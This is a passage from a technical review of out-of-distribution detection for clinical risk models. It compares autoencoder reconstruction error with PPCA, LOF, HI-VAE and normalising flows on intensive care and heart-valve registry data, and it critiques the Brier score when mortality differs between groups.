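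These experiments are old by machine learning standards, but later work by the same group reaches the same conclusion. In the doctoral thesis *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri (2026) writes that current methods can detect obvious OOD cases but struggle with subtler shifts. Other researchers have tested different detectors on similar records. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, for example, uses MIMIC-III to test two networks that estimate their own uncertainty. In these tests, the threshold is the 70th percentile of the familiar patients' scores, so 30% of those patients would count as OOD.

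### Why groups that differ can still be missed

To check that their groups differed from the remaining patients, Ulmer and colleagues used t-tests to compare the averages of all 588 features and counted the significant differences (p < 0.01). This count predicted detection poorly. The autoencoder detected newborns in MIMIC-III, who differed from the other patients on 69.9% of features, but missed elective admissions in eICU, who differed on 81.3%.

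In samples this large, a statistically significant difference can be tiny. With roughly 4,600 elective patients and 22,000 others in the training data, a gap of 0.04 standard deviations in a feature is enough for p < 0.01. If the feature is normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, that gap separates them with an AUROC of only 51%, and even a gap of half a standard deviation gives only 64%. Newborns differ from adults by far more than this. A healthy newborn has a heart rate of about 140 beats per minute and about half an adult's blood pressure, so many features lie outside the usual adult range at once.

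Ulmer and colleagues also plotted the eICU patients with t-SNE, a method that places similar records close together in two dimensions. The elective patients were scattered among the others. When two groups overlap like this, no method can separate them patient by patient, because many records could equally well belong to either. For example, a 65-year-old and a 75-year-old with pneumonia may have the same heart rate, temperature and blood pH. Intensive care increases the overlap because staff aim to keep oxygen, blood pressure and acidity within similar limits for patients of every age.

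Overlap may not be the whole explanation, because reconstruction error is also bad at detecting many small differences in the same direction. Suppose a record has 100 independent features, the autoencoder reconstructs each as its average, and every feature is 0.1 standard deviations higher in the new group. A classifier given the direction of the shift can add up the features and reach an AUROC of 76%. The reconstruction error squares each difference before averaging, so its mean rises only from 1 to 1.01. That increase is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.14 between patients, so the AUROC is only 52%.

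A membership model trained on the two groups could help show which explanation is right. If it also scored near 50%, the groups would probably be inseparable on these features, but if it reached 80%, the autoencoder would be missing a real difference between them. None of the three studies reports this comparison, so we can't attribute the low figures for age and ethnicity entirely to either the patients or the method.

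Age is also only one of almost 600 columns in the eICU data, so even a large difference in age hardly changes the average error. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* proposes a score for tabular data that uses the fitted prediction model to determine which variables matter. This would keep hundreds of minor columns from masking an important one, but it loses one advantage of the autoencoder, which doesn't depend on any particular prediction model.

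### Unusual patients and varied groups

In eICU, patients of other ethnicities had slightly higher errors than the familiar patients when the familiar group was Caucasian (AUROC 55.1%), but slightly lower errors when it was African American (47.4%). If the score measured only distance from the training group, both figures should be at least 50%.

One possible reason is that some groups are more varied than others. In the blood pressure example, suppose two groups have the same averages, but the difference between systolic and diastolic pressure varies twice as much in one group as in the other. An autoencoder trained on the less varied group detects the more varied group with an AUROC of 70%. If it is trained on the more varied group instead, it learns the same diagonal, so the less varied group still has lower errors and the AUROC is 30%.

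This may also have helped in the heart unit test. Many patients in a heart unit are recovering from similar operations, whereas other units admit people with many different conditions, so training on the heart unit and scoring everyone else is the easier direction. A hospital that moved a model the other way, from a general population to a heart unit, could get a much lower AUROC. Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not report that test. Researchers should run such tests in both directions.

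The size of a patient group also affects how well it is detected. Emergency and urgent admissions make up 87% of the patients in MIMIC-III, so when Ulmer and colleagues removed them, the autoencoder had only about 2,000 elective stays from which to learn the relations among 588 features.

### The same patient on different days

The test by days to discharge is unusual because the same patients can appear in both the training data and the scored data. Zadorozhny and colleagues trained the autoencoder on each patient's last day in intensive care and then scored earlier days. Its AUROC rose with the number of days left before discharge. A useful score should show this gradient, because patients a week from discharge have, on average, more abnormal values than those about to leave.

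This is the most encouraging result for clinical use, because it ties the score to something doctors recognise. It also means that a patient's score can change during their stay. The same patient can be OOD on Monday and ID-like on Friday. This is right for a discharge model, because Monday's record does not resemble the records used to develop the model. To compare the populations of two hospitals, an evaluator would need to score all patients at the same point in their stay. Otherwise a hospital that takes its measurements earlier would appear to have different patients.

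Most of the Amsterdam detectors gave higher scores to patients on a ventilator or receiving continuous dialysis. Zadorozhny and colleagues point out that none of the 56 features directly records either treatment, so the detectors have to identify these patients indirectly. Ventilated patients may not be very hard to identify, because the features include the volume of each breath, which staff usually read off the ventilator.

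Some of the groups are too small to support a conclusion. Most detectors recognised patients who died in the unit more easily than patients who moved to another hospital, as one would hope. But only ten patients in that test had died, and the researchers divided them into four with an autopsy and six without, so each patient in the smaller group determines a quarter of its AUROC.

The covid-19 group had 130 patients, enough to estimate its AUROC of 70% to within about five percentage points. If the errors of both groups can be rescaled to normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 10% of the familiar patients would flag about 30% of the covid-19 patients. At the start of a pandemic, a hospital might notice that the share of flagged patients had tripled, but it could not rely on the score to withhold the model's prediction from each patient with the new disease.

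### Why multiplying a value by 1,000 isn't always noticed

The autoencoder's AUROC for records with one multiplied feature stayed well below 100%, even though multiplying by 1,000 turns a heart rate of 80 into 80,000, which any detector should flag.

| Factor | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.5% | 76.4% |
| 100 | 88.4% | 83.9% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 86.6% |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues obtained these figures by repeating the test with 100 different features and averaging the results. They argue that multiplying a feature guarantees a clear difference, so the low scores at a factor of 10 show that detectors have a lot of room to improve. But if the feature's value is zero, multiplying it even by 1,000 leaves the record unchanged.

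The figures fit this explanation well. If the multiplication makes an obvious difference in 80% of cases and none in the other 20%, the average AUROC is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, and the average false alarm rate is 0.2 × 95% = 19%. The autoencoder's results on eICU were 90.0% and 22.0%. For MIMIC-IV, if 27% of cases were unchanged, the averages would be 86.5% and 26%, and the observed values were 86.6% and 28.5%. Several detectors that work differently also levelled off near the same values, which suggests that the test data, not the autoencoder, limits the results.

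The data must contain many exact or nearly exact zeros, because values that are merely close to zero can't account for so many failures. If a feature is standardised and normally distributed, only 0.08% of patients lie within 0.001 standard deviations of the average, so close that their values would still be ordinary after being multiplied by 1,000.

The way the researchers built the features makes such zeros likely. If a value never changes during a stretch, its standard deviation is zero and its skewness is usually set to zero too. This can easily happen in the shortest stretches, which cover a tenth of the series, and with the consciousness scores in eICU, which are whole numbers that may stay the same for hours. Standardisation also turns a column into zeros if it is identical for every patient. Ulmer and colleagues filled gaps with the mean, which standardisation turns into zero, so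 missing values could add more zeros in their study. Which of these zeros matter depends on whether the multiplication comes before or after standardisation.

The researchers changed only one column at a time, so the autoencoder would probably detect a real mix-up of units more reliably than it detected the changes in the table. A hospital that reports glucose in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre has values 18 times as high, which changes the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation in all seven stretches, or 28 of the 42 columns for glucose. But a simple check of each value against its plausible range would also catch most such errors.

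### Different patients or different recording?

The autoencoder's strongest result is its near-perfect detection of patients from a different database. But the databases also differ in how staff and software recorded the measurements and in how the researchers prepared them, so a high error could come from these differences rather than from the patients themselves.

Differences in how hospitals record data seem to play a large part in these high errors. An autoencoder trained on eICU gave the MIMIC-IV patient the higher error in 96.5% of comparisons with an eICU patient. MIMIC-IV comes from one Boston hospital, while eICU covers approximately 200 hospitals, according to *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*. If only the patients differed, many of those in Boston should resemble someone in eICU. Ulmer and colleagues also found that eICU and MIMIC-III patients formed almost completely separate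 groups on a t-SNE map. Physiology alone is unlikely to divide them so clearly, because adults in American intensive care units have the same organs and many of the same diseases.

The eICU and MIMIC-IV patients are much more similar in age and mortality than the detection results would suggest. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* compares 5,000 eICU patients with patients from MIMIC-IV and describes the eICU patients as a genuinely different population, with different data schemas and coding conventions. The mean ages were 63.2 and 65.0 years, and 9.2% and 10.9% died, respectively. With a standard deviation of about 17 years, the age difference alone would give an AUROC of 53%.

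The patients in the benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues differed more, with a mortality of 6.8% in eICU and 12.6% in MIMIC-IV. The databases therefore contain somewhat different patients, and severity of illness could contribute to the detection, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Even knowing exactly which patients died would separate these two cohorts with an AUROC of only 53%, because the great majority of patients in both survived.

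How the records are prepared can also change the mortality rate considerably. Ulmer and colleagues selected adults who stayed at least 48 hours from the same eICU database, but mortality in their dataset was 12.5%, almost twice as high. The two teams treated missing values differently, among other things. Such choices can also create differences between databases, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues prepared eICU with one published software pipeline and MIMIC-IV with another.

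The features depend on how each database records data. One of the six statistics is the number of measurements. If one database stored the heart rate every five minutes and another once an hour, they would hold 576 and 48 values per patient over 48 hours, and the count alone would identify the database for every patient. The minimum and maximum would also differ, because more measurements include more extreme values. If the values were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 48 would lie on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 576 about 3.1. If the pipelines first converted every series to one value per hour, the counts would carry much less information, but how each pipeline averaged values and filled gaps would still affect the other columns.

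The autoencoder is especially sensitive to such differences because they disturb the usual relations between features. For instance, it learns how far the maximum heart rate normally lies above the mean. If another database smooths its measurements, the maximum moves closer to the mean for every patient, and the reconstruction errors rise even if the patients are identical.

Ulmer and colleagues also tested how well their mortality models worked after the swap. An ordinary neural network had an AUROC of about 0.84 or 0.85 on its own database and 0.87 on the other one. The models could still rank patients by risk despite the differences that made the databases so easy to tell apart. This would be expected if the databases differed largely in how data were recorded, but it could also happen if the patients differed in ways that don't affect the ranking.

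The covid-19 test has a similar weakness. The patients came from the same Amsterdam unit, but their records belonged to a separate national collection set up during the pandemic. The public Amsterdam data end in 2016. Four years of changes in equipment and treatment, or differences in how the two collections process their data, could raise the reconstruction error for any patient from 2020. One rival detector had an AUROC above 90% for suspected as well as confirmed cases. If some of the suspected patients turned out not to have covid-19, that detector was responding at least partly to something other than the disease. A fairer test would compare covid-19 patients with other patients from the same unit in the same months.

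The split by care unit avoids part of the problem because all the patients come from one hospital and one database. The AUROC of 79.4% is therefore better evidence that the score can detect differences in the patients themselves. But staff in a heart unit may well measure blood pressure more often than staff elsewhere, and the features would reflect that.

Researchers could run a cleaner test with the existing data by training on some of the hospitals in eICU and scoring patients from the others, so that every record goes through the same software and preparation. They could also thin the measurements to the same frequency, leave out the counts, and see how far the AUROC falls. None of the three studies did this, and Zadorozhny and colleagues acknowledge that detecting patients from different hospitals is a relevant scenario they did not test.

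Whether sensitivity to how data are recorded is a fault depends on the use. A prediction model that relies on the maximum heart rate may give worse predictions if a hospital measures it differently, so an alarm would be useful. But an evaluator who wants to know whether an external hospital treats the same kinds of patients would mistake a difference in recording for a difference in patients. If a breakdown of the error by feature shows the largest differences in the number of measurements or in the gap between the maximum and the mean, the evaluator should check the hospital's monitors and software before concluding that its patients are different.

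## Tests against linear methods: does non-linearity help

An autoencoder can learn non-linear relations between features, which is a main argument for using one to compare patients. If those relations help to detect unfamiliar patients, an autoencoder should do better than a linear method. In a 2023 benchmark on eICU and MIMIC-IV by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), which is linear, did as well as the autoencoder on average.

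### What PPCA can and cannot represent

PPCA treats a record as a point on a plane plus random noise. With d components, the model for a record x, written as a column, is

x = μ + Wz + ε

where μ is the mean of the development data, W is a matrix with p rows and d columns, z holds d independent standard normal numbers, and ε is normal noise with the same variance σ² in every feature. The records therefore follow a normal distribution with covariance WWᵀ + σ²I. PPCA can represent the fact that eGFR falls as creatinine rises, but not that the fall flattens out. It also can't represent separate groups of patients, or a feature that varies more in some patients than in others.

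Ulmer and colleagues and Zadorozhny and colleagues score patients by their log-probability under this model. Apart from constants, a patient's unfamiliarity is then

(squared distance along the plane, in standard deviations) + p × e(x) / σ²

where e(x) is the reconstruction error of PCA or a linear autoencoder. The first term is the one that reconstruction error leaves out. In the blood pressure example, PPCA with one component gives exactly the Mahalanobis distance, so it flags the patient at (6, 6).

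A comparison with PPCA therefore changes two things at once. The autoencoder can follow curves, but its score ignores distance along the plane, so a gain from one could cancel a loss from the other. Among development patients, distance along the plane makes up, on average, a share of the total equal to the number of components divided by the number of features. Ulmer and colleagues used 588 features and 15 components, to match the size of their autoencoder's code, which gives a share of about 3%. The Amsterdam study's 56 features and 19 components give 34%.

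### The autoencoder and PPCA on intensive care records

The table gives detection AUROCs from the 2023 benchmark.

| Familiar patients | OOD group | Autoencoder | PPCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| eICU, Caucasian | Other patients | 55.1% | 59.1% |
| MIMIC-IV, heart unit | Other units | 79.4% | 75.1% |
| MIMIC-IV, same-day surgery | Other admissions | 63.1% | 61.4% |
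| eICU | One feature × 10 | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| MIMIC-IV | One feature × 10 | 76.4% | 76.9% |

The benchmark has ten comparisons between groups of real patients, excluding the multiplied features. PPCA had the higher AUROC in six, the autoencoder in two, and they tied in two. The average difference was less than 0.1 percentage points.

Many of these comparisons were unlikely to separate the two methods. Both score close to 100% between databases, where differences in recording make detection easy, and close to 50% for sex. The splits by ethnicity and care unit are more useful. Each method leads on one of them by about four points, and results varied by less than one point between repeated runs, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the gaps.

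The best evidence for the autoencoder comes from the heart unit. At a threshold that flags 10% of the unit's own patients, the autoencoder would flag about 45% of the other patients and PPCA about 37%, assuming both groups' scores can be rescaled to normal distributions with equal spread. That gain would be worthwhile if it also appeared in other hospitals.

An autoencoder can represent everything that a plane can, and curves as well, so the near-equality means that either the curved relations were weak, the unfamiliar patients also followed them, or training did not find them. The first explanation is plausible because of how the researchers built the features. For example, the mean heart rate over 48 hours is the average of the means for the two halves, if each half has the same number of measurements. Each variable has 42 overlapping columns, so much of the structure in the data is linear.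 A table of 15 distinct predictors, like the Dutch one, has less of this repetition, so non-linearity could matter more there.

In their 2026 paper, Azizmalayeri and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that autoencoders capture medical tables well and that linear, probability-based measures of similarity do not. The benchmark supports the first claim, but PPCA's results count against the second. The methods that failed badly in the benchmark were mostly confidence scores from neural networks trained to predict mortality. The 2026 paper does not test PPCA, and its simulated data contain no non-linear relationships to learn.

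### Reconstruction errors compared directly

Comparing an autoencoder's reconstruction error with PCA's avoids the problem of using two different scores. Bongaerts, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Benchmarking Outlier Detection Methods for Detecting IEM Patients in Untargeted Metabolomics Data*. They used blood samples from people who might have an inborn error of metabolism, a genetic disorder of the body's chemistry. Each feature is the amount of one substance in the blood. They trained 30 methods on samples from patients without such a diagnosis and measured how well each detected the patients who had one.

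| Dataset | Normal samples | Features | Autoencoder error | PCA error | Mahalanobis distance | Ten most extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasmus MC | Over 500 | 307 | 79% | 81% | 80% | 75% |
| Miller | 70 | 661 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| Radboudumc | 123 | 6,362 | 64% | 63% | 62% | 53% |

The autoencoder always scored within two points of PCA. The method in the last column ignores relations between features and averages a patient's ten most extreme standardised values. In the Miller data it did as well as the others, probably because those data included known markers for each disorder. In the Erasmus MC data, taking linear relations into account raised the AUROC from 75% to about 80%, and modelling non-linear relations gave no further improvement.

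Even the better scores would be hard to use in a clinic. At a threshold that detected 90% of the Erasmus MC patients with a disorder, the autoencoder also flagged 66% of the normal samples, and PCA 61%. Metabolic disorders are a special case because they can push a few substances far outside their usual range. Bongaerts and colleagues note that they tried only some of the possible settings for each neural network, so a better-tuned autoencoder might have done better.

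### Local outlier factor, HI-VAE and normalising flows

Other methods can also follow curved data. Local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded the data are around a patient with how crowded they are around the patient's nearest neighbours. If a patient's neighbours are three units away, but those neighbours are only one unit from their own neighbours, the score is roughly 3. LOF works without a neural network or any assumption about the overall shape of the data.

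HI-VAE is a variant of the autoencoder for mixed data, with a suitable probability distribution for each type of feature. A normalising flow is a neural network that transforms the development data into a standard normal distribution by reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, it can compute a density for any record:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det J|

where f is the whole transformation, p_z is the standard normal density, and J is the matrix of derivatives of f, which corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around the record.

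| Familiar patients | OOD group | Autoencoder | LOF | Flow | HI-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 96.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% | 56.7% |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 99.8% | 99.2% | 87.4% | 68.8% |
| eICU, Caucasian | Other patients | 55.1% | 56.0% | 61.1% | 44.3% |
| MIMIC-IV, heart unit | Other units | 79.4% | 73.5% | 31.8% | 79.1% |
| eICU | One feature × 10 | 80.5% | 84.4% | 70.2% | 50.0% |

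LOF comes close to the autoencoder in most tests and is better at detecting a multiplied feature. But it has to keep the development records to find a patient's neighbours, so a hospital can't share it as easily as a trained network.

HI-VAE did poorly between databases, and its AUROC was a puzzling 50.1% even when one eICU feature was 1,000 times too large. This may be because the software standardises each batch of test records by the batch's own mean and standard deviation, in which case multiplying a whole column has no effect. The eICU and MIMIC-IV tables also consist almost entirely of continuous columns, so they hardly test HI-VAE's ability to handle mixed data types. The model's 79.1% for the heart unit had a standard deviation of 13.4 points between runs, so one trained copy could be much better or worse than another.

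The flow gave both the best and the worst results. In the Amsterdam study, its AUROC was over 90% for covid-19 patients, while Zadorozhny and colleagues report only "above 70%" for both the autoencoder and PPCA. It also detected patients almost perfectly four or five days before discharge. Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest that non-linear interactions may have disadvantaged PPCA. But the autoencoder can also represent such interactions, so they don't explain why the flow did so much better than both.

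For the heart unit in MIMIC-IV, the flow's AUROC of 31.8% means that the unit's own patients looked more unfamiliar than patients from other units in 68% of comparisons. Flows are known to produce such reversals with images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) tested for them in all 47 tables of *ADBench* (2022), a general benchmark for anomaly detection. It counted a result as a reversal only if most other methods did better on the same data by a clear margin, since a low AUROC may just mean that the data are difficult. By this standard reversals were rare, and the flow had the highest average AUROC of the 14 methods, 85.8%, against 81.7% for LOF and 77.2% for PCA.

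The heart unit result would count as a reversal under any reasonable margin, because the six other methods in the benchmark that model the development data directly were all at least 28 points better. Kim and colleagues attribute the flow's success on tables to the tables having few features and weak correlations. Most of the ADBench tables have fewer than 100 features. The MIMIC-IV table is more like an image in both respects, with 378 columns of overlapping statistics. The Amsterdam table, on which the flow did well, has only 56 features, mostly separate measurements.

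Non-linear methods did not always beat PCA on the ADBench tables either. Three of the seven other deep learning methods that Kim and colleagues tested had a lower average AUROC than PCA.

### Finding similar patients

The latent code offers another way to test whether an autoencoder captures something useful. *Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning for Similar Patients Retrieval From Electronic Health Records* (2025) used codes to find the earlier patients most similar to each new patient, then predicted the new patient's outcome from theirs. The data came from 13,752 patients at the University of Kansas Medical Center (579 features) and 9,568 at the Medical College of Wisconsin (654 features).

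At Kansas, the study predicted acute kidney injury from each patient's five nearest neighbours. Ordinary distances gave an F1 score of 0.284 on the raw data and 0.330 on the codes of a plain autoencoder. A denoising autoencoder, which learns to repair records with some values replaced, reached 0.364. But a distance that gives more weight to features related to the outcome reached 0.381 on the raw data and only 0.333 on the plain autoencoder's codes. Other kinds of autoencoder did better with such distances, reaching up to 0.412. At Wisconsin, the codes seldom improved on the raw data with these distances, so the study concludes that the benefit depends on the dataset.

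The design also favours the autoencoders. The researchers tried 168 configurations of each kind of autoencoder and kept the one with the highest F1 score, whereas the raw data had no comparable settings to choose. They included PCA, but kept enough components to retain 99% of the variance. This hardly changes the distances, so the comparison doesn't show how well a linear code as small as the autoencoder's would do.

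### Sample size and number of features

A non-linear method usually has more parameters to estimate, so it needs more patients. For the 588 intensive care features, PPCA with 15 components has about 9,300 parameters, while the autoencoder that Ulmer and colleagues trained on MIMIC-III has about 91,000 weights. For the 15 Dutch predictors, all the means and covariances together make 135 parameters. An autoencoder with 75 hidden units and a five-number code would have about 3,200 weights, which is more than the number of patients in the internal test set available to train it. Stopping training early limits overfitting, but it may also prevent the network from learning weaker non-linear relationships.

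The flow's results partly fit this pattern. It did better when trained on eICU than on MIMIC-IV, which has a third as many patients, only some of whom come from the heart unit.

Linear methods also perform poorly when features far outnumber patients. At Radboudumc, with 123 normal samples and 6,362 features, Bongaerts and colleagues improved several methods by first reducing the data to 20 principal components. The AUROC rose from 63% to 84% for PCA error, from 61% to 82% for LOF and from 62% to 75% for the Mahalanobis distance. They computed the components from all the samples, including those from the patients to be detected, so a fixed model that a hospital applies to new patients might improve less.

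### A test of interactions alone

The comparisons so far don't separate unusual values of single features from unusual combinations of values, and patients in another group may have either or both. Ulmer and colleagues point out that a change in the patient population tends to appear as "a new configuration of covariates", but their corruption test rescales one feature at a time. To test the effect of combinations alone, researchers would have to change them while leaving each feature's own distribution unchanged.

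The simplest way to make artificial patients is to take development patients whom the autoencoder has not seen and shuffle each column separately. Each artificial patient then has one person's age, another's creatinine and a third's blood pressure. *TaskBridge* (2026) shows that, with enough data, shuffled records differ from the originals by exactly the total correlation, a measure of all the dependence between the features. Researchers can also shuffle only some columns. Shuffling eGFR alone, for example, would test whether the score detects a mismatch with age and creatinine.

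Shuffling also destroys linear relations, so a linear method can detect it too. In the blood pressure example, the linear autoencoder would detect shuffled records with an AUROC of 73%. To test whether non-linearity helps, researchers need a second set of artificial patients that keeps the correlations between features as well as each feature's distribution. They could draw correlated values from a normal distribution and convert them to each feature's real distribution, adjusting the draw until the correlations match those of the real patients. PPCA's average score would then be the same for real and artificial patients. If the autoencoder still gave the artificial patients clearly higher errors, it would have learned non-linear relations.

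In an extreme case, an autoencoder could detect shuffled records that PPCA cannot. Suppose half of patients take drug A and half take drug B, independently, and a third column records whether a patient takes exactly one of the two. No two columns are correlated, so PPCA gives every possible record the same score. Shuffling makes the third column wrong in half of the records. An autoencoder that had learned how the third column depends on the other two would have an AUROC of 75%, against 50% for PPCA.

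Outside medicine, Steinbuss and Böhm (2020) ran a version of the shuffling test in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data*. They fit a statistical model to ordinary records and generate outliers from the same model with the dependence between features removed. LOF with a very small neighbourhood detected these outliers best. They know the density of both groups, so they can also calculate the best result any detector could achieve. The same calculation could show whether an AUROC near 50% is due to the autoencoder or to overlap between the groups. *ADBench* also includes outliers of this kind, but both benchmarks remove linear as well as non-linear dependence.

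*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) comes closer to testing non-linear rules. The study trained an autoencoder on a million artificial records with 22 yes/no features, two of which were determined by others through a logical AND or OR, then broke one of these rules in 15,000 records. SHAP identified the right features in every broken record. However, the study tested only the explanations and not detection rates, and few hospitals have a million records.

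None of the three intensive care studies or the metabolomics and retrieval studies tested detection on records in which only the dependence between features had changed. The retrieval study came closest, with a denoising autoencoder trained on records in which some values had been replaced with other patients' values from the same column. This was the best variant with ordinary distances, which suggests that relations between features carry useful information, but not that those relations are non-linear. A development team could run both versions of the test on its own held-out records. If the autoencoder did no better than PPCA when the correlations stayed the same, the team would have little reason to prefer it for its non-linearity.

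## Studies of patients from other hospitals

Removing a patient group from the training data tests whether reconstruction error detects that group, but not whether a prediction model does worse on patients with high errors. Azizmalayeri and colleagues examined the second question in 2026 with data from the Netherlands Heart Registration, a national register of heart procedures. The patients had severe narrowing of the aortic valve and received a new valve through a catheter because open surgery was impossible or high-risk for them.

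The register holds 23,418 of these patients, treated at 16 hospitals from 2013 to 2023. The researchers used the five largest hospitals, with 10,693 patients, of whom 3.3% died within 30 days. They treated each hospital in turn as the external one. They fitted a logistic regression model for death within 30 days to a random 80% of the patients from the other four and used the remaining 20% for internal validation. This produced five models, each tested at the hospital left out of its development.

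### Two places of use and three questions

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that the meaning of an external validation depends on where doctors will use the model. The external patients serve as a stress test if doctors will use the model only at the development hospitals, but they are the patients who matter if the external hospital wants to adopt it.

| Where doctors will use the model | Question | Method |
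|---|---|---|
| Development hospitals | Does the model do as well on external patients once they match the development patients? | Weight the external patients by similarity and compare the result with internal validation |
| Development hospitals | How quickly does performance fall as patients become less similar? | Order the external patients by reconstruction error and evaluate each tenth |
| External hospital | Does the model do well on both familiar and unfamiliar patients? | Evaluate the ID-like and OOD groups separately |

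If the model does clearly worse even on matched patients, Azizmalayeri and colleagues advise against using it anywhere, including at the development hospitals, until the problem has been investigated further. If performance falls quickly as reconstruction error rises, they recommend a detector that withholds predictions for unfamiliar patients. If performance remains stable, they still want the result repeated in several external populations, because patients can be unfamiliar in many ways and those at one hospital differ in only some of these ways.

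Poor results in the ID-like group are more worrying for a hospital that wants to adopt the model, because the model is then failing on the kind of patient it was built for. If results are poor only in the OOD group, the model needs recalibration or retraining if that group is large. If the group is small, the hospital can use the model and withhold its predictions for those patients.

### Results at the five hospitals

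The researchers measured performance with the Brier score because it can be averaged across subgroups. They used the 90th-percentile threshold to separate ID-like from OOD patients.

| External hospital | Patients | Died within 30 days | Gap between internal and external score | Gap after weighting | OOD group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,672 | 2.8% | Yes | Smaller or gone | Substantial |
| 2 | 2,203 | 3.2% | None reported | – | Small |
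| 3 | 2,141 | 3.8% | Yes | Smaller or gone | Small |
| 4 | 2,005 | 3.9% | Yes | Smaller or gone | Substantial |
| 5 | 1,672 | 2.7% | Yes | Remains | Substantial |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that differences between patients explain most of the gap at hospitals 1, 3 and 4, and that the model remains reliable for patients like those in the development data. They think the model may be less reliable at hospital 5 than internal validation suggested.

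The Brier score rose with reconstruction error at all five hospitals, most clearly at hospitals 1, 3 and 4. At hospital 4, it rose gradually over the first nine tenths of patients and then sharply over the last tenth. The OOD group had a markedly worse score than the ID-like group at every hospital.

The results for Hospital 4 show that the advice depends on where the model will be used. Ordinary external validation suggests that the model tested there transfers poorly. Azizmalayeri and colleagues still consider it suitable for the four hospitals that supplied its development data, with a detector for the occasional very unfamiliar patient. They recommend adapting the model before using it at Hospital 4, which has too many OOD patients for a detector to be enough.

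The tenths are defined within each hospital, so the last tenth at hospital 2, which has few OOD patients, may contain people whose errors would be unremarkable at hospital 5. This makes the five curves hard to compare.

### Why the score could not explain hospital 5

At hospital 5, 2.7% of patients died, compared with 3.4% at the other four. Azizmalayeri and colleagues weighted hospital 5's patients to match the development patients on the predictors, but mortality rose only to 2.8%. If the predictors had explained the difference, it should have risen to about 3.4%. They therefore suggest that p(y|x) differs at hospital 5, meaning that a patient with the same recorded predictors has a lower risk of death there.

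No score based on predictors alone can detect such a difference. An evaluator could discover it only by comparing predicted risks with actual deaths.

However, the evidence that p(y|x) differs at hospital 5 is weak. About 45 of its patients died, compared with the 57 expected at a mortality of 3.4%. The 95% confidence interval for its 2.7% mortality runs from 2.0% to 3.6%, so chance could account for the whole difference. The weighted figure is even less certain, because weighting reduces the amount of usable data.

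Doctors at Hospital 5 also reached the heart through the femoral artery in the groin in only 55.8% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% at the other hospitals. Matching the other hospitals on this predictor alone would require weights of about 1.6 for patients with femoral access and 0.25 for the rest. The 1,672 patients would then give about as much information as 1,160 unweighted ones. Weights from two autoencoders may also fail to match the predictors properly, which would leave part of the difference in case mix.

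The access route could cause concept drift. Doctors often choose a non-femoral route because the femoral arteries are too narrow or diseased, which is a sign of a sicker patient. If the team at hospital 5 chose non-femoral routes partly by preference, a non-femoral route in the record would indicate a lower risk there than elsewhere.

The same feature may account for many of hospital 5's OOD labels. Only about 11% of patients at the other four hospitals had a non-femoral route. If the researchers standardised this yes/no feature and the autoencoder reconstructed it as its average, this feature alone would add about 0.5 to the reconstruction error of every patient with such a route, a large increase for a score that averages at most about 1 among development patients. A breakdown of the errors by feature would show whether hospital 5 has unusual patients or mainly uses an unusual route to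 the valve.

### The Brier score rises with mortality

A larger difficulty affects all five hospitals. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns against comparing Brier scores between groups in which the outcome is not equally common. For a patient with true risk q and predicted risk p, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term of the expected Brier score measures how wrong the prediction is. The second term remains even when the prediction equals the true risk, q, because the patient either dies or survives while the prediction is a probability. At low risks, this second term grows almost in proportion to q. If everyone in a group has a risk of 3.3% and the model predicts 3.3%, the expected Brier score is 0.032. If the risk and the prediction are both 6%, it is 0.056.

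Hoessly illustrates the problem with simulated outcomes based on an American health survey. About 7% of the people in the survey had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. Predictions of osteoporosis that were ten percentage points too high for everyone had a median Brier score of 0.064, while perfect predictions of smoking had a worse median score of 0.168.

When mortality is low, wrong predictions add little to the Brier score. Suppose a model predicts a 3.9% risk of death for a group of heart valve patients whose true risk is 7.8%. Their expected Brier score is 0.073, compared with 0.072 if the predictions were correct. For patients whose true risk is 3.9%, correct predictions give 0.037. Nearly all of the increase from 0.037 to 0.073 therefore comes from the higher mortality. Only 0.0015 comes from underestimating the risk by half, an error that would matter a great deal to a doctor.

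Heart valve patients with a high reconstruction error probably die more often, because many features that raise the error, such as a critical state before the procedure or very poor kidney function, also raise the risk of death. Even a perfect model could therefore have a worse Brier score in the OOD group at every hospital. Azizmalayeri and colleagues don't report mortality for the tenths or for the ID-like and OOD groups, so readers can't separate this effect from a real decline in the model's performance.

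The same effect could explain the pattern of gaps between hospitals. The table shows the Brier score that would result from predicting each population's own mortality rate for every patient in it.

| External hospital | Mortality there | Mortality at the other four | Brier score there | Brier score at the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 0.027 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 3.3% | 0.031 | 0.032 |
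| 3 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 0.037 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 0.037 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 2.7% | 3.4% | 0.026 | 0.033 |

Mortality alone produces a gap between the internal and external Brier scores at hospitals 1, 3, 4 and 5 and almost none at hospital 2, the pattern Azizmalayeri and colleagues found. But at hospitals 1 and 5 it makes the external score better than the internal one. This undermines their explanation for hospital 5, because fewer deaths than expected would improve the score there and so can't explain a worse one. If the external score was actually better, the gap doesn't indicate that the model is unreliable.

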